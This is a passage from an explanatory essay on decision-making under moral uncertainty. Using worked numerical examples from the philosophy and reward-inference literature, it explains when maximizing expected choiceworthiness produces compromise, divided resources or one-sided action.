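# Why maximizing expected value over uncertain values can produce one-sided action

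## Acting on several value hypotheses at once

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable or right, rather than about the facts. A person may know exactly how many cases of malaria her donation would prevent and still not know how much she owes to distant strangers, yet she must still decide what to do with the money. Catholic theologians argued over such cases in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits permitted an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem toward the end of the twentieth century, and much of the recent work treats it as a branch of decision theory, in which the agent gives each rival account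 of value a probability and weighs them against one another. Researchers who build machines that infer human goals from people's behaviour use nearly the same mathematics, with reward functions in place of moral theories.

An agent that reasons this way can make exactly the same choices as someone with no doubts about their values. Its uncertainty often doesn't lead it to act cautiously or to divide its effort among the values it considers possible.

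### The rule

A *value hypothesis* is one candidate account of what is valuable, definite enough to score every option the agent has. It can be a whole moral theory such as utilitarianism, a single contested claim (that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a person's, say), or a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation a machine might reach. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use *credence* for the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis and *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons to take an option according to that hypothesis. Credences sum to one. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the credences, and CW₁(a), CW₂(a) and so on for the choiceworthiness of option a. The expected choiceworthiness of a is then

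EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(a)

*Maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC, is the rule of choosing an option for which this sum is largest. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call it the most popular decision procedure in the literature, though they defend a rival. MEC applies the ordinary rule of expected value to uncertainty about moral theories, rather than to uncertainty about things like the weather or the stock market.

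### Ways of hedging

*Moral hedging* means letting more than one value hypothesis shape what one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase more broadly, to mean considering how much is at stake under each hypothesis as well as how probable it is. In that broad sense, an agent following MEC always hedges, even when it does exactly what is best according to a single hypothesis. In the narrower sense, people hedge in at least three ways that are easy to confuse: compromising, dividing their resources and keeping their options open.

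A compromise is a single option that does fairly well on several hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives at a welfare level of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, at 100, and Anne dies. If Susan splits the vial, both survive at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts exactly as much as human welfare. Treating only Anne has a choiceworthiness of 50 on either hypothesis. Treating only Charlotte has a choiceworthiness of 0 if chimpanzees don't count and 100 if they do, and splitting the vial has 49 and 98. Susan can therefore be certain that splitting is wrong in the strict sense that, whichever hypothesis is true, another option is better.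 Yet splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5, against 50 for each alternative. An agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would split the vial at any credence in the humans-only hypothesis between about 0.04 and 0.98.

Dividing resources is different because each part goes wholly to the use one hypothesis favours, and only the overall allocation is a compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and cannot decide between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours soup kitchens nearby. They think she should follow a principle they call Proportionality, under which a theory's share of her money equals her credence in it. Another of their cases shows that dividing a resource is not always a compromise. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Putting enough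 bricks in one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal, while leaving both shafts alone saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Here dividing the resource is the worst thing to do on any view that cares about either species, and the compromise is to lay no bricks.

Keeping options open is useful because of the later choices it allows. In a variant of Susan's case by MacAskill and colleagues, she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self with the conclusions she will reach about chimpanzees after long reflection. Under either hypothesis, buying the letter is a mistake, because she would do better to keep the money and treat the right patient at once. Buying it still seems sensible, because she doesn't know which patient that is and the letter would help her find out.

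### When a compromise wins

MEC sometimes favors a compromise between value hypotheses. Suppose an agent has credence p in hypothesis H1 and 1 − p in hypothesis H2. Option A scores 10 on H1 and 0 on H2, option B scores 0 on H1 and 10 on H2, and option C scores 8 on both. The expected scores are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B, and 8 for C. The agent therefore hedges by picking C when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, which is most of the range of possible credences. It picks A when p is above 0.8 and B when p is below 0.2.

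Now suppose C scores only 4 on each hypothesis.

| Option | Score on H1 | Score on H2 | Expected, p = 0.5 | Expected, p = 0.7 | Expected, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C, original | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C, lowered | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At p = 0.5, A and B both have an expected score of 5, and at any other credence one of them scores higher, so the lowered C never has the highest expected score. In general, if C scores c on both hypotheses, the agent picks it when p is between 1 − c/10 and c/10. This range narrows as c falls and disappears at c = 5.

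An agent who cared about compromise for its own sake might reasonably want the lowered C. A is worth nothing if H2 is true and B is worth nothing if H1 is true, so C is the only one of the three that secures something either way. But a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on H1 and 5 on H2, which is better than C on both. Although the toss will leave one hypothesis with nothing once the coin lands, this doesn't affect the ranking because MEC evaluates options only by their expected score.

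The arithmetic above assumes that a point on H1 is worth the same as a point on H2. But one can usually stretch or shift a theory's scale without changing what the theory implies. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls the resulting difficulty the Scale Problem. If we multiply every H2 score by ten, H2 still ranks the options as before, but at p = 0.5 the agent switches from the original C (now 44) to B (now 50). The sum therefore means nothing without an *intertheoretic comparison*, a statement of how a unit on one hypothesis compares with a unit on another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens this to an exchange rate between currencies, and doubts that having credence in two theories commits anyone to a particular rate.

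### One-sided action

With C at 4, an agent whose credence in H1 is 0.55 picks A, as does an agent who is certain of H1. *One-sided action* is choosing exactly what one would choose if one were certain of a single value hypothesis, whatever one actually believes. An observer who sees the agent take A cannot tell whether it is nearly undecided or entirely convinced. If C is restored to 8, the observer can infer from the same choice that the agent's credence in H1 is at least 0.8, but still not that the agent is certain.

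Some one-sided action is harmless. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight, but she isn't sure. If she orders the risotto, she acts just as a convinced vegetarian would, and she loses nothing if animal welfare has no moral weight. One-sided action is puzzling when the hypotheses conflict and the agent still acts as if she gave one of them no credence.

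*My Favourite Theory* is a rule that produces such behaviour by design. An agent following it does whatever is permissible according to the hypothesis in which it has most credence, and disregards the rest. Gustafsson thinks many people live this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. In the example above, the agent takes A at every credence over one half, even when C scores 8 on both hypotheses, and would still do so if C scored 9.9.

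Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does not require one-sided action, but an agent's credences and options can produce it, and the view she ends up acting on need not be the one she thinks most likely. Makins describes a lottery winner who is 40 percent confident in an impartial view and 60 percent confident in a view on which family comes first. On the impartial view, giving the winnings to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and giving them to relatives scores 10. On the family view, the scores are 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. MEC would have her give everything to the charity, whereas My Favourite Theory would have her give everything to her family. She would look firmly convinced in either case, even though under MEC she would be acting on the view she thinks less likely to be true.

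My Favourite Theory has the advantage over MEC that it needs no exchange rate between theories. But it has serious problems of its own, including that its results depend on how one counts theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Even if all 98 versions favour one option, My Favourite Theory selects the option utilitarianism favours. Gustafsson replies that anyone who feels the 98 versions belong together already has a principle for grouping theories, and could add it to My Favourite Theory. That seems a fair but incomplete answer, since the principle still has to be found.

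He nonetheless rejects the rule, having earlier co-written a defence of it, because of its results over time. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and is about to learn of an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4. It doesn't know which theory the argument will support. It will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, it takes the first option either way. Before the agent learns of the argument, that plan has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, while always taking the second option has an expected value of 4. Since ε is less than 1/4, following its favourite theory makes the agent do worse in expectation on both theories. This objection doesn't rely on comparing units of value between theories, so a defender of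 the rule cannot answer it by denying that such comparisons make sense.

### Why only the mean matters

The formula for expected choiceworthiness averages the scores that the hypotheses give each option, weighted by credence. This average is itself a scoring function, so following MEC is the same as being certain of that function and maximizing it. For a single choice, this follows directly from the formula. It also holds, less obviously, for an agent that acts over many steps in an unpredictable world.

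Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove it for reinforcement learning, where a machine follows a *policy* (a rule for choosing an action in each state) and collects rewards as it goes. They adapt an earlier result for small, finite problems by Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had shown how to derive a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. Let R be the unknown reward function, R̄(s) the average reward for state s across all the candidates, Sₜ the state at time t, and γ a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. For any policy π,

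E_R [ E_π [ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ) ] ] = E_π [ Σ γᵗ E_R [ R(Sₜ) ] ] = E_π [ Σ γᵗ R̄(Sₜ) ]

The left side averages the total reward that π would earn under each reward function. Once the policy is fixed, the machine's path through the world does not depend on which reward function is the true one, so we can average over reward functions before averaging over paths. This swap also requires the total to be finite on average, which follows from the proof's assumption of bounded rewards with either discounting or a fixed horizon. Moving the average over reward functions inside the sum then gives the ordinary return under R̄. A policy is therefore best for the uncertain agent exactly when it is best for an agent certain of R̄.

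The choice is the same if the agent cares about regret, the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got under the true hypothesis. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows why for a one-off choice among actions. The agent's choice doesn't change the best attainable reward, so minimizing expected regret is equivalent to maximizing reward at the mean. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same result for whole policies. In the running example with C at 4 and p = 0.5, the expected regret is 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so the compromise is still the worst of the three.

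The spread between hypotheses therefore has no effect of its own. At p = 0.5 and with C at 8, the averaged scores for A, B and C are 5, 5 and 8. An agent with no moral doubts who valued the options at 5, 5 and 8 would also choose C, so the uncertain agent's choice of C involves no caution. If A instead scored 1,010 on H1 and −1,000 on H2, and B scored the reverse, their averages would still be 5. The agent would then reject a C that was certain to score 4 in favor of A or B, each of which has an even chance of scoring 1,010 or −1,000.

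Averaging over value hypotheses doesn't make an agent cautious, so designers who want caution have to add it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot infers a distribution over what its designer might have meant, and a separate risk-averse planner uses that distribution to choose actions. Averaging also doesn't protect the agent from a hypothesis with tiny credence and enormous scores, which can dominate the mean by itself. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) traces this problem, called fanaticism, to the expected value theory on which maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is modelled.

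The identity assumes that the agent learns nothing more about which hypothesis is true while it acts. If the agent receives evidence and responds to it, its path depends on the true reward function, and the two averages can no longer be separated so simply. Susan's $5 letter is worth buying because it provides evidence she can respond to. Without such evidence, whether an agent following MEC compromises or divides its resources depends on which options are available and how they score on average.

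## Why resources go to one hypothesis when returns do not diminish

Money is a good test of how an agent treats rival value hypotheses. A donor can divide it in any proportion, so her options do not force her to give it all to one cause. An agent following MEC will still often give everything to one cause, however large the sum, unless later dollars achieve less than earlier ones.

### Torn Up

Torn Up is the name that Kaczmarek and colleagues give to the case of Jane, who is choosing between deworming pills and soup kitchens. To see what MEC would have her do, they suppose that she has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. Let d be the percentage of her fortune that goes to deworming. The gift scores 5d + (100 − d) on the first theory, which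 is 100 + 4d, and d + 5(100 − d) on the second, which is 500 − 4d. Its expected choiceworthiness is

EC(d) = 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises until d reaches 100, so Jane should give everything to deworming, which scores 340. Giving everything to soup kitchens scores 260, and splitting the money 60/40 to match her credences scores 308.

One percentage point of the fortune has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if spent on deworming and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 if spent on soup kitchens. These scores don't depend on how much Jane has already given, so deworming is the better choice for every percentage point, and she maximizes the expected score by giving it the whole fortune.

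The size of the first theory's lead does not matter either. With credence p in that theory, moving a percentage point to deworming changes the total by 8p − 4. At 51 percent the gain is only 0.08, but Jane still gives everything to deworming, while at 49 percent she gives it nothing. At exactly 50 percent every division scores 300, so MEC is indifferent among them. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that MEC permits a proportional split only by coincidence, either in a tie like this one or where returns diminish at exactly the right rate. They count this against MEC, though they grant that the particular result depends on their simple assumptions. One of these is the exchange rate between the theories. If every score on the second theory were doubled, Jane would give her whole fortune to soup kitchens.

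The same thing happens with time. A robot stands on the middle one of three squares in a row and can move one square per turn or stay put. It has 50.1 percent credence that each turn on the left square is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing, and 49.9 percent credence that this is true of the right square instead. It never observes a reward, so it can't find out which. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever. A thousand turns on the left square have an expected value of 501, against 499 on the right. Sharing the time between the two would waste a turn in the middle at each crossing, but that isn't the real obstacle, since a robot that could jump straight across would still get only 500 from an even division. A gap of 0.2 percentage points in credence settles what the robot does for the rest of its existence. (There is an argument that both reward functions favour this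 policy over taking turns, if one judges it before knowing the credences.)

### The shape of the frontier

Each option can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its score on hypothesis H1 on the horizontal axis and its score on H2 on the vertical axis. The *Pareto frontier* is the outer edge of these points, made up of the options for which no other option scores higher on one hypothesis without scoring lower on the other. With credence p in H1, all the points that share an expected score lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p). As this line slides outward, toward higher expected scores, the last option it touches is the one MEC selects.

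Jane's frontier is a straight segment with a slope of −1, running from (100, 500), where soup kitchens get everything, to (500, 100), where deworming does. At 60 percent credence her line has a slope of −1.5, so it is steeper than the frontier and last touches it at the deworming end. Any credence above one half also gives a steeper line, and therefore the same corner. At exactly one half, the line lies along the frontier and every point on the frontier has the same expected value.

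Splitting the money does even worse when the frontier curves inward. Suppose each charity becomes more effective as it grows, so that a share x of the money achieves x² of what the whole could. An even split then achieves 0.25 on each hypothesis, so its expected score is 0.25, while giving everything to either charity has an expected score of 0.5 at even credences. No credence makes a split best. If a share x achieves √x instead, the frontier bulges outward and an even split achieves 0.71 on each hypothesis. The best split now changes smoothly with credences. At 60 percent credence in H1, Jane would give about 69 percent of her money to deworming, and at 61 percent she would give about 71 percent.

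In the earlier table, the original option C lies outside the line from A to B, and the lowered C lies inside it. The coin toss between A and B lies on the line, so where a frontier dips inside the line, lotteries between A and B can extend it out to the line but not beyond.

A real frontier may well bulge outward in some places and bend inward in others. As its credence changed, an agent would then move gradually along the bulges and jump across the dents. The jumps matter because credences are rough. If an agent has 48 percent credence in a hypothesis when it should have 52, it will choose a slightly wrong mixture on a rounded frontier, but on a straight one it can put all its resources at the wrong end of the frontier.

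### Common ground and antagonism

Whether the frontier bulges depends partly on whether some options do well on both hypotheses. We can see this by adding squares to the robot's world. The table gives the value of a turn on each square.

| Square | If the left hypothesis is true | If the right hypothesis is true | Expected, at 50.1 percent credence in left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
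| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Shared, leaning left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Shared, leaning right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.600 |
| Hostile, left | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 |
| Hostile, right | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.698 |

With only the two shared squares added, the robot chooses the one that leans left, which is very slightly better than the one that leans right. It gives up 0.3 on the hypothesis it thinks more likely and gains 0.5 on the other. It stays on one of the shared squares at any credence between 0.375 and 0.625. Its choice still flips at a credence of one half, but the flip now changes the value under each hypothesis by only 0.2 per turn, instead of 1.

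With the two hostile squares added instead, the robot goes to the left one and stays. If the right-hand hypothesis is true, this is worse than never moving. The flip at one half also has a larger effect, changing the value under each hypothesis by 1.6. If all six squares are available, the robot chooses the hostile square over the shared ones, so adding options that help one hypothesis at the other's expense can displace a good compromise.

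In this example, antagonism between the hypotheses does not lower their combined score. The two scores of a hostile square add up to 1.4, and those of a shared square to 1.2. Antagonism instead removes every middle option good enough to lie outside the line between the extremes.

However, MEC can still choose a compromise when hypotheses oppose each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a second case, Procreation, in which Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which here favours funding more births, and anti-natalism, which favours preventing them. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets. They suggest scores of 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. Dividing the money evenly between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, because the two gifts cancel, while giving it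 all to nets scores 3 on both. If a point counts equally on both scales, MEC never divides the money. It gives everything to nets, the compromise option, when Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is between 0.35 and 0.65, everything to fertility when her credence is higher, and everything to contraception when it is lower.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "hybrid good" for a use of resources that does well on several views at once. Its example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom. Suppose an agent is unsure between two such views, value on each view is proportional to resources, and the best use on either view is worthless on the other. If a hybrid achieves a fraction h of the maximum on both views, MEC selects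 it when h is greater than the larger of the two credences. If the credences are 60 and 40 percent, the hybrid must achieve more than 60 percent of the maximum on each view.

Forethought doubts that good hybrids between views of this kind are common. Two people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which deity to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both deities. The longest essay on the question in Forethought's *Better Futures* series argues more generally that the value obtainable from a given quantity of resources probably has a fat tail, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than nearly all others. A good hybrid would have to be one of those few uses on both views, which would be a coincidence. Part of the evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their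 most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for a claim about all possible uses of matter, although the essay adds that uncertainty about whether the tail is fat is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed.

The prospects are better when there are many hypotheses. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people each own a galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. None of them cares about the others' simulations. Acting separately, each would fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for each of them.

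The same arithmetic applies to one agent whose credence is spread evenly over a million hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis assigns 1,000 to its own favoured use, 1 to a use common to all of them, and 0 to everything else. Each favoured use then has an expected score of 0.001 and the common use has a score of 1, so the agent puts everything into the common use, even though no hypothesis ranks it first. Forethought's million people would need taxes or contracts to stop some of them from free-riding, but the single agent would not. By contrast, Forethought calculates that a hybrid good for only two parties with linear values can at most double what each gets.

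### How quickly returns must fall

So far a unit of resources has had the same value however many units went before it. Economists often describe diminishing returns with a formula that has one adjustable number, η (eta). If x is the amount of resources devoted to a hypothesis, the value achieved on that hypothesis is

v(x) = x^(1−η) / (1 − η)

When η is 0, the value is just x. As η rises, each further unit adds less. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm of x replaces it. For every η, one more small unit adds value at the rate x^(−η).

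An agent with credence p in H1 and 1 − p in H2 has a budget of 1 and gives a share x to H1. It should keep moving resources until the last unit has the same expected value on both sides:

p × x^(−η) = (1 − p) × (1 − x)^(−η)

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − x) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/η)

Each hypothesis's share is therefore proportional to its credence raised to the power 1/η. The same rule holds for more than two hypotheses. The table shows the percentages that go to H1 and H2.

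| η | Credences 0.51 and 0.49 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 55 / 45 | 75 / 25 |
| 1 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 |
| 0.5 | 52 / 48 | 69 / 31 | 99 / 1 |
| 0.1 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 | Less than a billionth to H2 |

At η = 1, the agent splits its resources exactly in proportion to its credences. This is the "right rate" at which MEC happens to agree with Kaczmarek and colleagues. When η is below 1, the split exaggerates differences in credence. At η = 0.1, an agent with 60 percent credence in one hypothesis divides its resources almost as if it were certain of it. When η is above 1, the split is more even than the credences.

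Strictly one-sided action never occurs in this model when η is above zero, because the first unit given to a hypothesis has unlimited marginal value. This is a peculiarity of the formula. With other curves, the first unit for H2 may be worth less than the last unit for H1, in which case H2 gets nothing. A guarantee that a hypothesis gets something is of little use unless it specifies how much.

The guarantee can mean little in practice, as the robot example shows. If the robot's next turn on a square is worth 1/(1 + ln n) after n turns there, returns diminish slowly. After a thousand turns, another is worth about 0.13, and after a million, about 0.07. As long as the robot discounts the future at some rate and neither credence is zero, it will visit both squares infinitely often. With 50.1 percent credence favoring the left square, it crosses to the right almost at once. With 90 percent, it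 first spends about 3,000 turns on the left. With 99 percent, it would spend about 10⁴² turns there first, so in practice it never crosses.

The formula also assumes that both hypotheses use the same scale. If every score on H2 counts w times as much, H2's share is proportional to (credence × w)^(1/η), so a small η magnifies the effect of w as well as that of the credence. Take credences of 0.6 in H1 and 0.4 in H2, with w = 2. At η = 1, H2's share rises from 40 to 57 percent. At η = 0.1, it rises from 2 to about 95 percent. The exchange rate between hypotheses, w, is what an agent is least likely to know, yet an agent with nearly linear returns needs to know it much more accurately than one whose returns diminish quickly.

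### Small donors and large ones

A donor whose gift is small relative to what others already spend on a cause faces nearly linear returns, even if returns to the cause as a whole are not linear. Her gift covers only a short stretch of the returns curve, and almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In Procreation, Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore assume that multiplying Jane's gift to fertility, contraception or malaria multiplies its effect by the same factor, since her wealth is small relative to global spending on these causes.

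Suppose other people spend $1 billion on deworming and $1 billion on soup kitchens, and value on each hypothesis is the logarithm of total spending on its cause, so that η = 1. For a donor with credence 0.6 in the deworming hypothesis and 0.4 in the soup kitchen hypothesis, the first dollar has one and a half times as much expected value if it goes to deworming. If she has $10,000 to give, she gives all of it to deworming, because the last dollar is worth only a thousandth of a percent less there than the first. She would divide her money only if she had more than $500 million to give. With $10 billion, she would give $6.2 billion to deworming and $3.8 billion to soup kitchens. If her credences were 0.51 and 0.49, she would start to divide her money at about $41 million. If nobody else were spending anything, a donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would divide any amount 60/40.

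Other people's spending can also reverse the choice. If others spend only $500 million on soup kitchens, a small donor with 60 percent credence in the deworming theory should give everything to soup kitchens. Her giving is as one-sided as before, and it now favours the theory she thinks less likely. But one-sided giving by a small donor is much less troubling, because it brings overall spending closer to the division she would choose if she controlled all of it.

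An agent that controls most of the resources cannot rely on others to balance its choices, and it may use enough resources for its returns to diminish. Whether they do depends on what would cause the decline. Charities, for example, run out of people to treat, and the next project is usually worse than the last. Forethought points out that practical limits like these may not persist at the largest scales. Distant regions of the universe are much alike, so if value is simply the sum of wellbeing, twice as many galaxies would yield about twice as much value. A total utilitarian with very odd priorities could still face diminishing returns. If the aim were to maximize the chance of creating infinite value, the most promising approaches would come first, and later resources would add less and less to that chance.

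The other possibility is that value levels off. Forethought argues that many hypotheses that cap the total value of any world, however large, are linear in practice. If the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, anything humanity does changes the total only slightly, so humanity is like the donor with $10,000. Returns fall noticeably only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to approach. Forethought considers such views implausible, partly because they can rank one gamble above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

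Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory on which returns diminish for a different reason. On most existing theories, the best strategy is to find the kind of life that produces the most value per unit of resources and copy it as many times as possible. On the saturation view, near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value, and their total value has a limit, so variety is valuable in itself. In the default version, value grows roughly linearly with the number of very similar experiences until that number becomes large. Even an agent certain of this view would spread its resources over many kinds of experience.

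The essay considers whether a preference for variety might only reflect uncertainty about what is valuable, and argues that a uniform world still seems worse after allowing for this. Under MEC, uncertainty would explain the preference only if the agent had some other reason to hedge. A weighted average of linear value functions is itself linear, so an agent unsure among them would still fill the universe with copies of the single thing with the highest average score.

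### When modest resources satisfy one hypothesis

The hypotheses often differ in how quickly their returns diminish. For example, a person might be unsure whether what matters is her own community's flourishing, which has a limit, or the total amount of happiness, which doesn't.

Forethought's work on moral public goods includes a relevant example, although it concerns one person's preferences. Spending $x on basic goods is worth √x, and spending $y on simulations of oneself is worth 0.025y. The next dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the constant value of a dollar spent on simulations, when x reaches 400. Someone who controlled all the world's wealth ($100 trillion in the example) would therefore spend $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations.

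If the score is instead √x on H1 and 0.025y on H2, the answer at even credences is the same, with $400 going to H1. In general, H1 gets 400 × (p/(1 − p))² dollars. An agent with 90 percent credence in H1 would devote $32,400 to it. At 99 percent it would devote about $3.9 million, leaving more than 99.99999 percent of the $100 trillion to H2, which it considers almost certainly false. With even credences and a budget below $400, the agent would give everything to H1. If it then grew rich without changing its beliefs, it would look like a firm believer in H1 at first and in H2 later.

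*Convergence and Compromise* predicts a similar pattern in people's spending. Returns on self-interested wants mostly diminish quickly, so as societies become richer, deliberate spending should shift toward the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. The essay notes that these need not be altruistic, since someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items. It also gives some evidence against a strong shift toward altruism. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. These figures are weak evidence about the model itself, because the other 94 percent could be going to self-interested wants whose returns diminish just as slowly.

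A similar result holds in population ethics, with the number of lives in place of the budget. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected moral value increasingly favours the options that rank higher on the total view and critical-level views, even when credence in those theories is low. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, and a critical-level view does the same after subtracting a fixed amount for each person. If the stakes under a rival theory grow more slowly than the number of lives, these views eventually outweigh it at any fixed nonzero credence.

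In the $100 trillion example, H1 scores only 20 at even credences, while the whole budget would have given it 10 million, because a square root keeps growing, though slowly. A hypothesis that modest resources can satisfy may do much better. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a possible future in which most people hold commonsense values that one galaxy could almost fully satisfy, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other accessible galaxy, each gets nearly its best possible future. Forethought concludes that giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views would sacrifice very little on a cosmic scale, and that humanity should aim to do so.

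In that story the groups reach the arrangement by trade, and the first group has something to trade with. A single agent following MEC will set aside the Milky Way only if the exchange rate between the two hypotheses justifies it. Forethought puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 20 billion. Suppose each is worth 1 on the linear hypothesis, while on the satiable hypothesis the first galaxy devoted to it is worth M and any more add nothing. With credence p in the satiable hypothesis, the agent sets a galaxy aside if p × M is greater than 1 − p. If the best possible future is worth equally much on both hypotheses, M is 20 billion, and a credence of one in ten billion is enough. If a galaxy well used is worth equally much on both, M is 1, and the credence must exceed one half. If M is 0.01, the credence must exceed 99 percent. In every case, at least 19,999,999,999 galaxies go to the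 linear hypothesis.

Forethought acknowledges that how much it matters to provide for satiable views depends on this choice. *Better Futures* gives the example of an agent who divides its credence equally among one unbounded utilitarian view and two bounded ones. On all three views, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A very good society confined to the solar system is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the bounded views. Its average value is about 0.53, so it achieves more than half the value of the best feasible future while using almost none of the resources.

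But Forethought rejects this way of setting the scale. Astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. An agent that fixed the value of the best feasible future at 1 would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion in choices whose effects had not changed. That seems absurd, and the scales Forethought finds more plausible give the unbounded view more influence over choices among good futures. However, Forethought notes that an unbounded view might have very little influence in our world if each view has only a limited amount to spread across possible worlds, because on an unbounded view the most important worlds are those where far more value is attainable than in ours.

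A suitable exchange rate is not enough if the satiable hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other galaxies. *Better Futures* mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives on which settling other star systems might be a catastrophe. It also describes bounded views that add up good and bad things separately. On one of these, if a solar system's worth of good things is enough for a mostly great future, then a solar system's worth of bad things is enough to prevent one, even if spread across the 10²² stars within reach. If an agent takes such a view seriously, reserving one galaxy for it achieves little, because what the agent does with the rest can still make the future terrible on that view.

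## Extreme options that one hypothesis rates very highly

A donor can split her budget among a few uses, but an agent that designs a drug or plans a robot's route may compare a million candidates and carry out only one. It cannot set aside a share for each value hypothesis, so the result is good according to a hypothesis only if the chosen candidate happens to score well on it. Whether that happens depends mainly on how rare extreme scores are.

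### Searching among normal scores

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in H1 and 0.4 in H2 and is choosing among a million options. The options' scores on each hypothesis are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each option's score on H1 is independent of its score on H2.

An option's expected choiceworthiness is a + b, where a is 0.6 times its score on H1 and b is 0.4 times its score on H2. The variances of a and b are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16. How common a pair (a, b) is depends on

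exp( −a²/0.72 − b²/0.32 )

Among all the options with the same total t, the most common are those for which a/0.36 = b/0.16. For these options, a is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) × t, or about 69 percent of the total, and b is the other 31 percent. With normal distributions, these are also the average contributions.

The best of a million options typically scores about 4.0 on H1 and 2.7 on H2. If the agent were certain of H1, it would find an option that scores about 4.9 on H1 and, on average, 0 on H2. By hedging, it gives up less than a fifth of the achievable H1 score and gets more than half of the achievable H2 score. A donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 split her money 69/31 for the same reason when a share x of it achieved √x. Options with normally distributed scores form a round cloud, and its edge curves outward as that donor's frontier did.

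The agent compromises because two fairly high scores are much more common than one extremely high score. If both hypotheses had equal weight, options scoring 4 on each would be about nine million times as common as options scoring 8 on one and 0 on the other.

### When one extreme score decides

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Suppose that under each hypothesis, an option's chance of scoring above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and one option in a million scores above 1,000.

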